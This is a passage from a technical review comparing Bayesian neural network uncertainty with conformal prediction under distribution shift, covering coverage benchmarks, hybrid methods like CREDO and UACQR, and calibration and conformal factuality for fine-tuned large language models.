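Under the hard shift, deep ensembles were better than split conformal prediction at indicating which predictions had larger errors, an advantage that coverage doesn't measure. The median rank correlation between interval width and error size across the datasets was 0.65 for ensembles and about zero for split conformal prediction, whose intervals all have the same width. Someone with time to check only some predictions could start with the ensemble's widest intervals, even though the ensemble covered only 60% of cases.

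Lawal and colleagues also tested the weighted conformal method of Tibshirani and colleagues. It returned an infinite interval for 98% of cases in the extrapolation datasets, which is the right response when no calibration data exist nearby. But on the concrete data, it gave about eight finite intervals per run, and these contained the true strength only 67% of the time.

On ordinary test cases, conformal methods often come clearly closer to the target coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested predictions of physics simulation results with a coverage target of 90%. Two conformal methods reached 89%, while Monte Carlo dropout reached 77% and an ensemble of five networks only 52%. The five networks were all accurate, but their predictions were too similar to reflect their remaining errors. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) likewise found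 that intervals from Bayesian networks were too narrow on ten benchmark functions, while a method combining Bayesian and conformal approaches came close to 90% coverage.

### What earlier benchmarks found

The first large benchmarks of uncertainty under distribution shift did not include conformal prediction. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia et al. (2019) compared variational networks, dropout, ensembles and temperature scaling on images, text and ad clicks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew. Ensembles did best overall, and five models were enough for most of the benefit. Variational networks did best on handwritten digits but were hard to train on larger problems.

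Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild corruptions but became much less reliable as the corruption increased. On the advertising data, it made the probabilities worse once the inputs had shifted. A conformal threshold has a similar weakness because it is also a correction learned from familiar data.

Kompa and colleagues turned the predictions from this benchmark into 95% credible sets and measured their coverage. The table shows their results for handwritten digits. The results for rotated digits are averages over angles from 15 to 180 degrees.

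| Method | Coverage, ordinary | Labels per set | Coverage, rotated | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 99.7% | 1.0 | 47% | 1.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.8% | 1.0 | 52% | 2.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.9% | 1.1 | 55% | 2.3 |
| Variational network | 100.0% | 1.5 | 71% | 4.9 |

The variational network has the highest coverage on rotated digits, but its sets contain almost half of the labels. Random sets of that size would contain the correct digit 49% of the time, compared with 17% for sets the size of the single network's. Much of the extra coverage therefore comes from listing more digits. Some of the misses are also debatable, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

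The same study found much lower coverage for ensembles than Lawal and colleagues did, even on familiar inputs. On concrete strength, Kompa's ensemble intervals covered 59% with a target of 95%, while those of Lawal and colleagues covered at least 92% on every dataset, including concrete. The results probably differ because the groups built their intervals differently. Kompa and colleagues used the spread of 40 networks' predictions, which leaves out measurement noise. Lawal and colleagues also trained each network to estimate that noise and included it in the intervals.

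### How to compare the methods fairly

A fair comparison has to take both coverage and width into account, because an interval that includes every possible answer always has perfect coverage. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a target of $1 - \alpha$,

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance from the answer to the interval}$$

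The distance is zero if the interval contains the answer, and lower scores are better. With a 90% target, missing by one unit costs as much as making the interval 20 units wider. These are the average scores at an input of 100 in the worked example:

| True curve beyond 1 | Conformal, around the line | Bayesian line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 248 | 70 | 1,958 |
| Stays at 1 | 1,950 | 1,416 | 5.5 |

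If the line continues, the Bayesian model wins even though its interval is 17 times as wide as the conformal one.

Elsewhere, extra width does more harm than good. In *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning*, Verbii (2026) gave a Bayesian network a worst-case band, which allows for every function that fits the data and stays within a size limit. Under covariate shift, the band kept its coverage on all the datasets, but in most of the tests its interval score was worse than that of split conformal prediction and even that of a constant band that ignored the inputs.

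An infinite interval has an infinite score, so if a method abstains by returning one, the comparison should report separately how often the method gives a finite interval and how often those intervals contain the true value. The methods should also have the same information. In Lawal's comparison, only the weighted conformal method was given the unlabelled test inputs, while the conformal methods had to set aside a fifth of their training data for calibration.

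Results for familiar and unfamiliar inputs should be reported separately, because overall coverage depends on the mix of test cases, as in the camera example. Grefsrud and colleagues evaluated 130 very distant points separately from their 10,000 ordinary test points. Even when inputs overlap with the training data, failures can be missed in average coverage. Under Lawal's soft shift, coverage for most methods was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average.

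In the worked example, the 8% coverage at an input of 100 is an average over training sets, so estimating it requires repeated training. With a single training set, every prediction at 100 has the same slope error. For most training sets, the conformal interval would contain almost none of the new measurements, but it could contain up to 90% of them if the slope happened to be nearly right. Taking a thousand more measurements at 100 would not show how unusual the training set was.

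Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, found that results depended heavily on the training set even for familiar inputs. They trained six methods on 50 random subsets of each size. With 50 training examples, the standard deviation of measured coverage between subsets was about 5 percentage points for Monte Carlo dropout and 17 for SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights visited late in training. Rankings also changed with the amount of data. On a dataset of building energy use, dropout was clearly better than an ensemble when both were trained on 50 examples, but clearly worse when both were trained on 200.

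Repeated measurements of the same object can make conformal prediction look better than it is. The jet-engine data contain many records from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues split these records at random, the calibration set included engines that were also in the training set, so the calibration errors were too small. Split conformal prediction then covered 90% of records from new engines, compared with 96% when they kept each engine's records in one set. When they grouped records by how long the engine had left to run, coverage in the worst group was 78% with the random split and 90% with the split by engine.

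Coverage has no meaning for inputs without a correct label, so Ovadia and colleagues reported confidence and entropy for these. When they showed letters to digit classifiers, most methods gave highly confident answers. When they showed house numbers to CIFAR-10 classifiers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, although ensembles were better calibrated on heavily corrupted images. A method can therefore do well on one kind of unfamiliar input and worse on another. A comparable measure for conformal prediction is how often a digit classifier gives a shoe a one-label prediction set, relative to how often it gives a real digit one.

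## What happens when a Bayesian model is combined with conformal prediction?

Conformal prediction can correct a Bayesian model whose sets cover too much or too little on familiar inputs, and a Bayesian model's uncertainty estimates can be used to decide where a conformal method widens its sets. The aim of combining them is to get reliable coverage on familiar inputs and wider sets on unfamiliar ones. Coverage is always reliable as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases. Whether the sets widen on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the two methods are combined, and in the simplest version calibration can narrow sets that the Bayesian model had made wide.

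### Calibration can shrink sets that were usefully large

*On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) compares a model's credible sets with conformal sets built from the same probabilities. Suppose the model's 95% credible sets contain the correct label for 99% of the calibration images. Conformal prediction with a 95% target then picks a threshold that makes the sets smaller. That threshold applies to every later image, including images far from the training data, where the credible sets' coverage may not have exceeded 95% to begin with. If the credible sets contain the correct label for only 88% of the calibration images, the threshold instead makes the sets larger for every image.

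Suppose a classifier gives a blurred image the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06 for its five most likely labels. The 95% credible set contains all five, which total 0.96. The refined score adds up probabilities starting with the most likely label. If calibration with this score gives a threshold of 0.8, the conformal set contains only the first three labels. Any threshold below 0.95 makes the conformal set a subset of the credible set for every input, so its coverage can't be higher than the credible set's on any collection of images. With the simple score, which uses one label's probability at a time, this is only a tendency.

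Scemama and Kapusta tested this combination on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 ordinary images for calibration, then measured coverage on corrupted ones. The table shows the results on the calibration images with a target coverage of 95%. The Monte Carlo method is a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that reduces computation by using small batches of training data.

| Method | Coverage of credible sets | Labels per credible set | Labels, simple score | Labels, refined score |
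|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Mean-field | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 | 2.37 |
| Monte Carlo | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Laplace, last layer | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 | 2.66 |

Calibrating the Monte Carlo network with the simple score removed about one label per set on familiar images. On corrupted images far from the training data, this lowered coverage by about 20 percentage points. The mean-field network's sets lost a similar number of labels, and its coverage fell by about 10 points. But calibration made the single network's sets larger, and they covered more of the corrupted images.

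A second experiment used X-ray computed tomography scans, each showing one of 11 organs. The networks learned from scans in one viewing plane, and the shifted test set showed the same organs in another. Calibration removed about one label per set from the Monte Carlo network's sets, which lowered coverage on the new view by 21 percentage points. It added about 0.3 labels per set to the single network's sets, which raised coverage by 10 points. Whether calibration shrinks or enlarges the sets can depend on the target coverage. The ensemble's credible sets covered 96% of the calibration scans when the target was 95%, so calibration shrinks them, but only 98% when the target was 99%, so calibration enlarges them.

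Scemama and Kapusta conclude that someone who mainly wants to capture the correct label on unknown inputs is generally better off using these Bayesian networks without conformal prediction. But the larger sets are less informative on ordinary images. The Laplace sets contain half of the ten labels on average, and 8.56 at a 99% target. The comparison also partly reflects a difference in targets, because a set labelled 95% that covers 99% is really a 99% set. When Scemama and Kapusta raised the conformal target to 99%, the Monte Carlo network's sets contained 3.02 labels with the simple score, slightly more than the 2.82 in its 95% credible sets. A user who wants larger sets as protection against unfamiliar inputs can therefore choose a higher target instead of relying on a model that happens to be underconfident.

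Set size does not fully explain coverage. On corrupted images, the mean-field credible sets were smaller than the Monte Carlo ones but contained the correct label more often. Both networks were less accurate on these images than the single network and the ensemble, in line with what Izmailov and colleagues found, but their credible sets contained the correct label more often. The evidence is limited to two image collections and a few methods, and the Monte Carlo results come from a single training run. Still, it suggests an easy check before calibration, which is to measure how often the credible sets already contain the correct label.

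### When the Bayesian model is wrong

Calibration is more clearly useful when a bad prior or a wrong noise model has made the credible sets unreliable. The usual method is to score each candidate answer by its density under the posterior predictive distribution and choose the cut-off by conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, under certain technical assumptions, the resulting sets have the lowest Bayes risk of all sets with the same coverage. A good prior therefore makes the sets more efficient, and their average coverage doesn't fall if the prior is bad.

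Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, apply this score in full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. To decide whether an answer $y$ belongs in the set for a new input $x$, the method adds the pair $(x, y)$ to the training data and refits the model. It then ranks all the cases by how well they fit, and keeps $y$ unless the new case is among the worst-fitting share $\alpha$. Refitting a Bayesian model for every candidate would take far too long. Fong and Holmes instead keep the posterior samples $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(T)}$ from the original data and give each one a new weight:

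$$\tilde w^{(t)} = \frac{f_{\theta^{(t)}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{s} f_{\theta^{(s)}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the density that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the candidate. Samples of $\theta$ that give the candidate a higher density count for more, as they would after refitting with the candidate included.

They tested the method on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a target coverage of 80%. With a sensible prior, the credible and conformal intervals both covered 81%. With a prior that strongly favoured too little noise, the credible intervals covered only 56%, while the conformal intervals still covered 81% and were about 60% wider. On a breast cancer dataset, the credible sets covered 99% and the conformal sets covered 81%. The conformal sets contained an average of 0.81 labels, because some were empty. In a simulation with five groups with different noise levels,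 coverage ranged from 52% to 100% across groups for the credible intervals, but only from 79% to 84% for the conformal intervals.

In all of these tests, the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. Fong and Holmes warn that the reweighting may break down if the new case has very high leverage, meaning a strong pull on the fitted model, as inputs far from the training data often have. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to 100 measurements between −1 and 1, a measurement's pull on the slope depends on the square of its input. A candidate at an input of 100 contributes 10,000 to the sum of squared inputs, while the 100 real measurements together contribute about 33. The refitted line therefore passes close to any candidate, so exact full conformal prediction keeps every possible answer. That is sensible for an input so far away, but split conformal prediction with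 the residual score doesn't widen its range in this way because it never refits the model.

The reweighting misses it too, because it can only change the weights of slopes already in the sample. With 8,000 samples, the slopes extend about 0.6 on either side of the posterior mean, so the interval at an input of 100 would end about 60 units from the prediction only because no sampled slope lies farther out.

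### A Bayesian reading of the threshold

Conformal prediction can itself be derived by Bayesian reasoning. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) treats the true miss rate for a given threshold as an unknown average. Bayesian quadrature estimates such an average by modeling the unknown function behind it as random. The $n$ calibration scores, in order, divide the range of possible scores into $n + 1$ intervals. If the scores are independent and continuous, the shares of the population that fall into these intervals, $U_1, \dots, U_{n+1}$, follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, whatever the population is. This distribution is uniform over all ways of dividing a whole into $n + 1$ parts.

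If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, the miss rate is the total share of the slots above it. Each slot has an average share of $1/(n+1)$, so the expected miss rate is

$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}$$

Requiring this to be at most $\alpha$ gives the split conformal rule. Snell and Griffiths use the same approach to derive conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. Their upper bound on the expected loss holds for every prior over the loss distribution that is consistent with the calibration data, so the user doesn't have to choose a prior.

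The Bayesian version gives the whole distribution of the miss rate as well as its average. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. Being 95% sure that it is at most 10% requires using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th.

Snell and Griffiths compared the two rules on photographs containing several kinds of object, where the loss was the share of objects that the prediction set missed. Over 10,000 random splits, ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the target loss in 43.76% of trials. Their rule, set to exceed the target in at most 5% of trials, did so in 5.11%, and the average set grew only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels. In a simulation with ten calibration cases, ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials and their rule in 0.11%, so their rule can be much stricter than intended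 when data are scarce.

This makes conformal prediction more reliable for a particular calibration set, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs. The distribution describes uncertainty about the population of scores, not about the network's weights, and the calculation doesn't use the new input. Snell and Griffiths state that their guarantees fail if the data in use don't come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

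*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with scores from a Bayesian model. On the diabetes data with the bad prior, the model's credible intervals covered 49%, while the combination covered 80%. When the answers formed two separate clusters, the combination returned two short intervals with a total length of 2.07, while split conformal prediction returned one interval of length 4.82 that included the empty space between the clusters.

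Wu and colleagues also report 80% coverage under distribution shift on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that differ from those in ImageNet. Only the network's original training data came from outside ImageNet-A. The calibration and test images both came from it, so the conformal assumption still held. The result shows that calibration can adapt a network to a new collection once labelled examples from it are available.

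### Widening intervals where the model is unsure

Other designs use a Bayesian model or an ensemble to decide where an interval should be wide. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) modifies conformalized quantile regression, which trains a lower and an upper curve and then shifts both by the same amount at every input. The gap between the curves represents noise in the outcome. The shift is meant to correct errors in the curves themselves, so it should be larger where the curves are less certain. In a medical study, for example, patients from a rarely sampled group might have very similar outcomes, which calls for a narrow gap but a large shift.

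Their method, UACQR-S, trains many versions of each curve, for example on random subsets of the data, and measures how much they differ at each input. If $g(x)$ is the standard deviation of the versions, the interval is

$$C(x) = \big[\, q_{\text{low}}(x) - t\, g_{\text{low}}(x), \;\; q_{\text{high}}(x) + t\, g_{\text{high}}(x) \,\big]$$

and the calibration set determines the single number $t$. Suppose the curves for the strength of a material are 4 units apart at every temperature. The versions differ by 0.2 units at familiar temperatures and by 3 units at 300 degrees. If $t$ is 2.5, the method adds 0.5 units at each end at familiar temperatures and 7.5 units at 300 degrees, where the interval becomes 19 units wide. In the earlier example the prediction at 300 degrees was 40 units too high, so even this interval would miss.

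The formula can also cause the harm that Scemama and Kapusta describe. If the original curves cover too many calibration points, $t$ is negative, and the interval shrinks most where the versions disagree most. With $t$ at −0.5, the interval is 3.8 units wide at familiar temperatures and only 1 unit wide at 300 degrees. Rossellini and colleagues note that curves from neural networks typically cover too few points, which makes $t$ positive. A second variant, UACQR-P, sorts the curves at each input and uses calibration to choose how extreme a curve to take.

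EPICScore, which Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, introduce, works with any conformal score. It divides the calibration set in two and fits a Bayesian model to the scores in the first half, to predict how large a score is likely to be at each input. The new score is the predicted probability of a score no larger than the one observed:

$$s'(x, y) = F\big(s(x, y) \mid x, D\big)$$

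The second half of the calibration set then provides the threshold in the usual way. Suppose the original score is the size of the error. In a region with plenty of data, the Bayesian model predicts a normal distribution for this score, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. In a region without data, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 3. A threshold of 0.9 sets the margin at the 90th percentile of each distribution, which is 1.8 units in the first region and 4.8 in the second.

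In a demonstration with almost no training data for inputs between 7 and 8, EPICScore's intervals widened in that range, while ordinary conformal intervals stayed narrow. Its prediction sets also grew for unusual photographs. For classifiers, however, EPICScore amounts to using the refined score with the Bayesian average of the probabilities. Essentially the same combination lost coverage on corrupted images in Scemama and Kapusta's experiments, because calibration can still shrink every set.

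### CREDO

Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, keep the Bayesian widening and the conformal correction separate. "Credal" refers to working with a set of plausible distributions instead of a single average. For a 90% target, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a Bayesian model to the training data and draw many samples of its weights. At each input, every sample gives its own lower and upper limit for the middle 90% of answers.
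2. Discard the most extreme limits, a share $\gamma/2$ on each side. The lowest remaining lower limit and the highest remaining upper limit form an envelope $[\ell(x), u(x)]$.
3. For each calibration case, compute the distance from the answer to the envelope, which is negative if the answer lies inside:

$$s(x, y) = \max\{\ell(x) - y, \; y - u(x)\}$$

4. Take the usual conformal threshold $\hat\tau$ of these distances and return $[\ell(x) - \hat\tau, \; u(x) + \hat\tau]$.

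An adaptive version trims less where the nearest training examples are far away, which makes the envelope wider there.

Suppose the samples' intervals for the material are all 4 units wide. At 50 degrees their positions differ by only 0.4 units after trimming, so the envelope is 4.4 units wide. At 300 degrees they differ by 12 units, so the envelope is 16 units wide. A user can see that 4 units of each width come from noise and the rest from disagreement among the samples. If the envelopes cover slightly too much and $\hat\tau$ is −0.1, each one narrows by 0.2 units. Because this correction is the same everywhere, it can't remove most of the extra width at 300 degrees, whereas a negative multiplier in UACQR-S can.

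Cabezas and colleagues tested the methods on 12 datasets, each with 30 random splits. Overall, every method's intervals contained close to 90% of the true values. They also compared outliers, the 5% of test cases in the sparsest surroundings, with the most central fifth. The table compares adaptive CREDO with ordinary conformalised quantile regression (CQR) on seven of the datasets. It shows how wide each method's intervals were for outliers relative to central cases, and how often they contained the outliers' true values.

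| Dataset | Width ratio, CREDO | Width ratio, CQR | Outlier coverage, CREDO | Outlier coverage, CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1.15 | 0.83 | 92% | 87% |
| House prices | 1.64 | 1.36 | 92% | 89% |
| School results | 0.99 | 0.90 | 87% | 79% |
| Wave energy | 1.25 | 1.16 | 84% | 85% |
| Health spending | 1.11 | 1.13 | 90% | 89% |
| Superconductors | 1.09 | 1.14 | 91% | 87% |
| Power systems | 0.96 | 1.00 | 89% | 91% |

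On the concrete data, the ordinary method gave outliers narrower intervals than central cases, and CREDO reversed this. CREDO had the lower ratio on the last three datasets, although the difference for health spending is well within the margin of error. A higher ratio did not always mean better coverage, for example on the wave energy data. EPICScore had a clearly better interval score than CREDO for house prices, a power plant's output and the noise of aircraft wing sections.

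It is hard to say what caused CREDO's gains, because it used a Bayesian neural network while all the competing methods used decision trees for their basic predictions. Lawal and colleagues found that the choice of base model can matter more than whether a method is conformal. The outliers came from random splits of the same data, so the calibration sets contained similar cases. The results therefore apply to sparse parts of a familiar population, not to inputs from outside it.

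### Width that calibration never checks

UACQR, EPICScore and CREDO all keep the marginal guarantee of conformal prediction. For EPICScore and CREDO, coverage at individual inputs also provably approaches the target as the data grow. For CREDO, this requires that the Bayesian model can represent the true relation and that its posterior concentrates on it. The result holds for almost every input that the training distribution produces, so it does not apply to a material at 300 degrees if no material has been measured above 100.

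At an input far from the training data, the extra width of the interval comes entirely from the Bayesian model. Suppose two Bayesian models agree between 0 and 100 degrees, where all the calibration data lie, but at 300 degrees one has a standard deviation of 5 units and the other 50. If the conformal score divides each error by the model's standard deviation, calibration gives both models the same multiplier, say 1.64. At 300 degrees, one model's interval extends 8 units on either side of the prediction and the other's extends 82. The same coverage theorem applies to both, and we can't tell from the calibration data which is better. If the prediction is 40 units too high, only the wider interval contains the true value.

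The Bayesian model's uncertainty can also fail to grow at all far from the training data. CREDO's envelope can't extend beyond its most extreme posterior samples, so trimming less doesn't help if they all continue the same wrong trend. EPICScore often uses Monte Carlo dropout, and in experiments by Grefsrud and colleagues, dropout's predictions almost all agreed far from the data. Reweighting the calibration cases doesn't help either, because it requires some cases near the new input.

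*Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) makes the widening depend directly on each input's distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how much each feature varies. The method uses a calibration set with extra cases near the edge of the data to fit a lower and an upper polynomial curve that enclose the model's errors at each distance. Its allowance for error is the midpoint of the two curves up to the farthest training input, and the upper curve beyond that. It then returns a probability box, a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every distribution within this allowance of the model's prediction.

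In one demonstration, the model learned the curve $y = x^3$ from 40 noisy points between −4 and 4 and made predictions from −8 to 8. The box enclosed the observations across the whole range, while a variational Bayesian network failed to do so outside the training range. This success depends on the upper curve continuing to bound the errors beyond the distances where they were measured, so the method still relies on extrapolation, though of a different kind.

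Chen and Ferson also tested the method on eight standard datasets, holding out cases by their distance from the centre. It covered 100% of both near and distant cases in every dataset. The variational network covered between 89% and 100% of the distant cases, which left little room for improvement, and the paper doesn't report how wide its predictions were.

The width of the boxes varied greatly between datasets. Chen and Ferson divide it by the range that contains the middle 90% of answers in each dataset. For distant cases, this ratio was 1.2 for the resistance of yacht hulls, 2.3 for Boston house prices, 13 for concrete strength and 242 for a ship's propulsion system. The boxes for the propulsion system were almost as wide for familiar cases, at 235 times the range, so in practice they are less informative about the answer than the range itself.

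## Does the contrast carry over to large language models?

The contrast carries over to large language models, but less sharply. Conformal guarantees fail, as they do for smaller networks, when the questions or answers come from a new source. Bayesian methods still reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but in recent tests a much simpler correction did about as well.

"Far from the training data" is also harder to define for a language model. It learns from an enormous collection of text that its users mostly can't inspect, so they can't tell whether a question is new to it. Researchers usually train a model further on one set of questions (fine-tuning) and then test it on another. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that this is a weak test. On one collection of school science questions, a Qwen3 model scored 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8%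 after, so its answers depended almost entirely on what it had learned earlier. Questions far from the fine-tuning data may be close to something in the original training text.

### A posterior over a small adapter

A bell curve over all 7 billion weights of a language model is far too large to compute. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, instead put a distribution over a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an input $a$, the layer's output becomes

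$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With eight rows in $A$ and eight columns in $B$, the adapter has only 65,536.

Laplace-LoRA starts from an adapter trained in the ordinary way and fits a bell curve around its weights. The adapter still has about 6 million weights, so the method treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two smaller matrices. It then linearizes the model in the adapter weights, which turns the bell curve over weights into one over the scores of the possible answers. To make a prediction, it samples scores from that curve and averages the resulting probabilities. The method can choose the width of the prior from the training data, without a validation set.

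Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. They then tested it on other science questions and on four subject groups from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Laplace | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 16.1% | 6.4% |
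| Other science, easier | 77.7% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| Other science, harder | 67.9% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 8.8% |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 45.1% | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 39.1% | 38.4% | 25.5% |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| Health | 48.3% | 49.1% | 34.2% | 17.9% |

Laplace-LoRA reduced calibration error everywhere, but the error was still large on the least familiar subjects. If all of the calibration error on law questions came from overconfidence, the ordinary model's average confidence was about 73% and the Bayesian model's was about 62%, while both answered 37% of the questions correctly. Applying the method only to the last layer hardly improved calibration on law and made it slightly worse on engineering.

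The original weights $W_0$ are the same in every sample from an adapter's posterior, so the posterior mainly measures uncertainty about what fine-tuning should have changed. If the model learned a false statement from its original training text and fine-tuning did not cover it, the samples will probably all repeat it.

### Newer adapters and a simpler rival

Later methods differ mainly in where they put the randomness. BLoB learns a separate mean and variance for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) describes TFB, which searches for the largest amount of noise that can be added to a finished adapter while barely worsening its fit. ScalaBL learns a distribution over only a few numbers per adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant. In tests on models with 7 to 30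 billion weights, it lowered calibration error by up to 84% and used about 1.2 times the usual training resources.

Samplawski and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen3 models, again fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and testing on MMLU. The table gives calibration errors for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the average across biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

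| Method | OpenBookQA | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| TFB | 4.1% | 16.8% |
| BLoB | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| ScalaBL | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1% | 11.4% |

Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, beat every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA on the unfamiliar subjects. This is surprising because Ovadia and colleagues found it unreliable on heavily corrupted images, but these exam questions may be a milder shift. On OpenBookQA, however, Laplace-LoRA was worse calibrated than the ordinary adapter, with a calibration error of 15.2% compared with 4.6% for the 14-billion-weight model.

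Bayesian adapters helped more when fine-tuning data were scarce. On a test of common sense with 160 training examples, BLoB reduced the 8-billion-weight model's calibration error from 26.4% to 12.6%. With 10,234 examples, it reduced the error from 5.3% to 3.5%. Temperature scaling reached 13.2% with 160 training examples, but it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled examples, which someone with so little training data is unlikely to have.

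Samplawski and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, on yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Every method became much less accurate as they added noise to the scans. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter remained confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The Bayesian methods also need more computing resources. Most of them averaged ten samples, each requiring a full pass through the model. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes, but its memory use grew steeply with model size.

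### Removing claims until the rest is right

A prediction set can't list every acceptable biography. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead treats an answer as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes the true statement naming the farm where he was born. A vaguer answer stands for a larger set, so removing doubtful details has the same effect as widening an interval.

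The method needs only the model's outputs, not its weights:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and gives each one a score. One good score comes from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim.
2. For each of $n$ calibration questions, people check the claims. The question's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold at which all the claims that remain are true, and stay so at any higher threshold.
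3. The usual conformal rule picks a threshold $\hat q$ from these scores.
4. For a new question, the method deletes every claim that scores below $\hat q$ and joins the rest into an answer.

Suppose an answer has four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the extra answers, and only the third is false. The threshold must be above 2, so the method also loses the true fourth claim. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the rank argument gives

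$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three collections. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly a quarter to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the steps raised it by about the same amount.

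The score measures agreement, so it shares a weakness with ensembles. If GPT-4 generates a different false birthplace each time, the claim gets a low score and is removed, but if it repeats the same mistake in all five extra answers, the claim gets the highest score.

A mathematical argument can also stop making sense when steps are deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

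A bigger practical problem is that an answer with no claims counts as correct. If 40% of answers are empty and about 83% of the others are free of errors, the method reaches a 90% target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) found that a fixed 90% target left very little of the original answers, and proposed letting the target vary between questions. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) found that the trade-off remains with newer models, testing GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B as agents that decide when to search for more evidence. Stricter targets increased the share of answers whose claims all had support, but left fewer claims and more empty answers.

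### Changed models, prompts and topics

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch between calibration and use by setting the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some ways of scoring claims were more robust, but they removed many more true claims and weren't consistently better on Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M.

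In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers came out empty. The developer would also have to know in advance roughly how many false claims to expect.

Milder changes do less damage. *COFT* (2026) describes a different conformal method, designed to reduce bias in a model's reasoning, and tests it on LLaMA-2-13B with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 91% on familiar prompts, 88% on prompts in a different style and 87% on prompts about different topics. If no kind of prompt becomes more than $\rho$ times as common as before, the miss rate can grow at most $\rho$-fold, so

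$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \rho\alpha$$

The estimated $\rho$ for the new topics was 1.4, which gives a guarantee of 86%. The guarantee falls to zero at a $\rho$ of 10. For a topic missing from the calibration prompts, $\rho$ is infinite, so these results provide little evidence about truly new topics.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues. The adapted method gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones, based on numerical summaries of their meaning. On MMLU, it had better coverage than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed. The method still needs some calibration prompts that resemble the new ones.

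### Holding back when hypotheses disagree about harm

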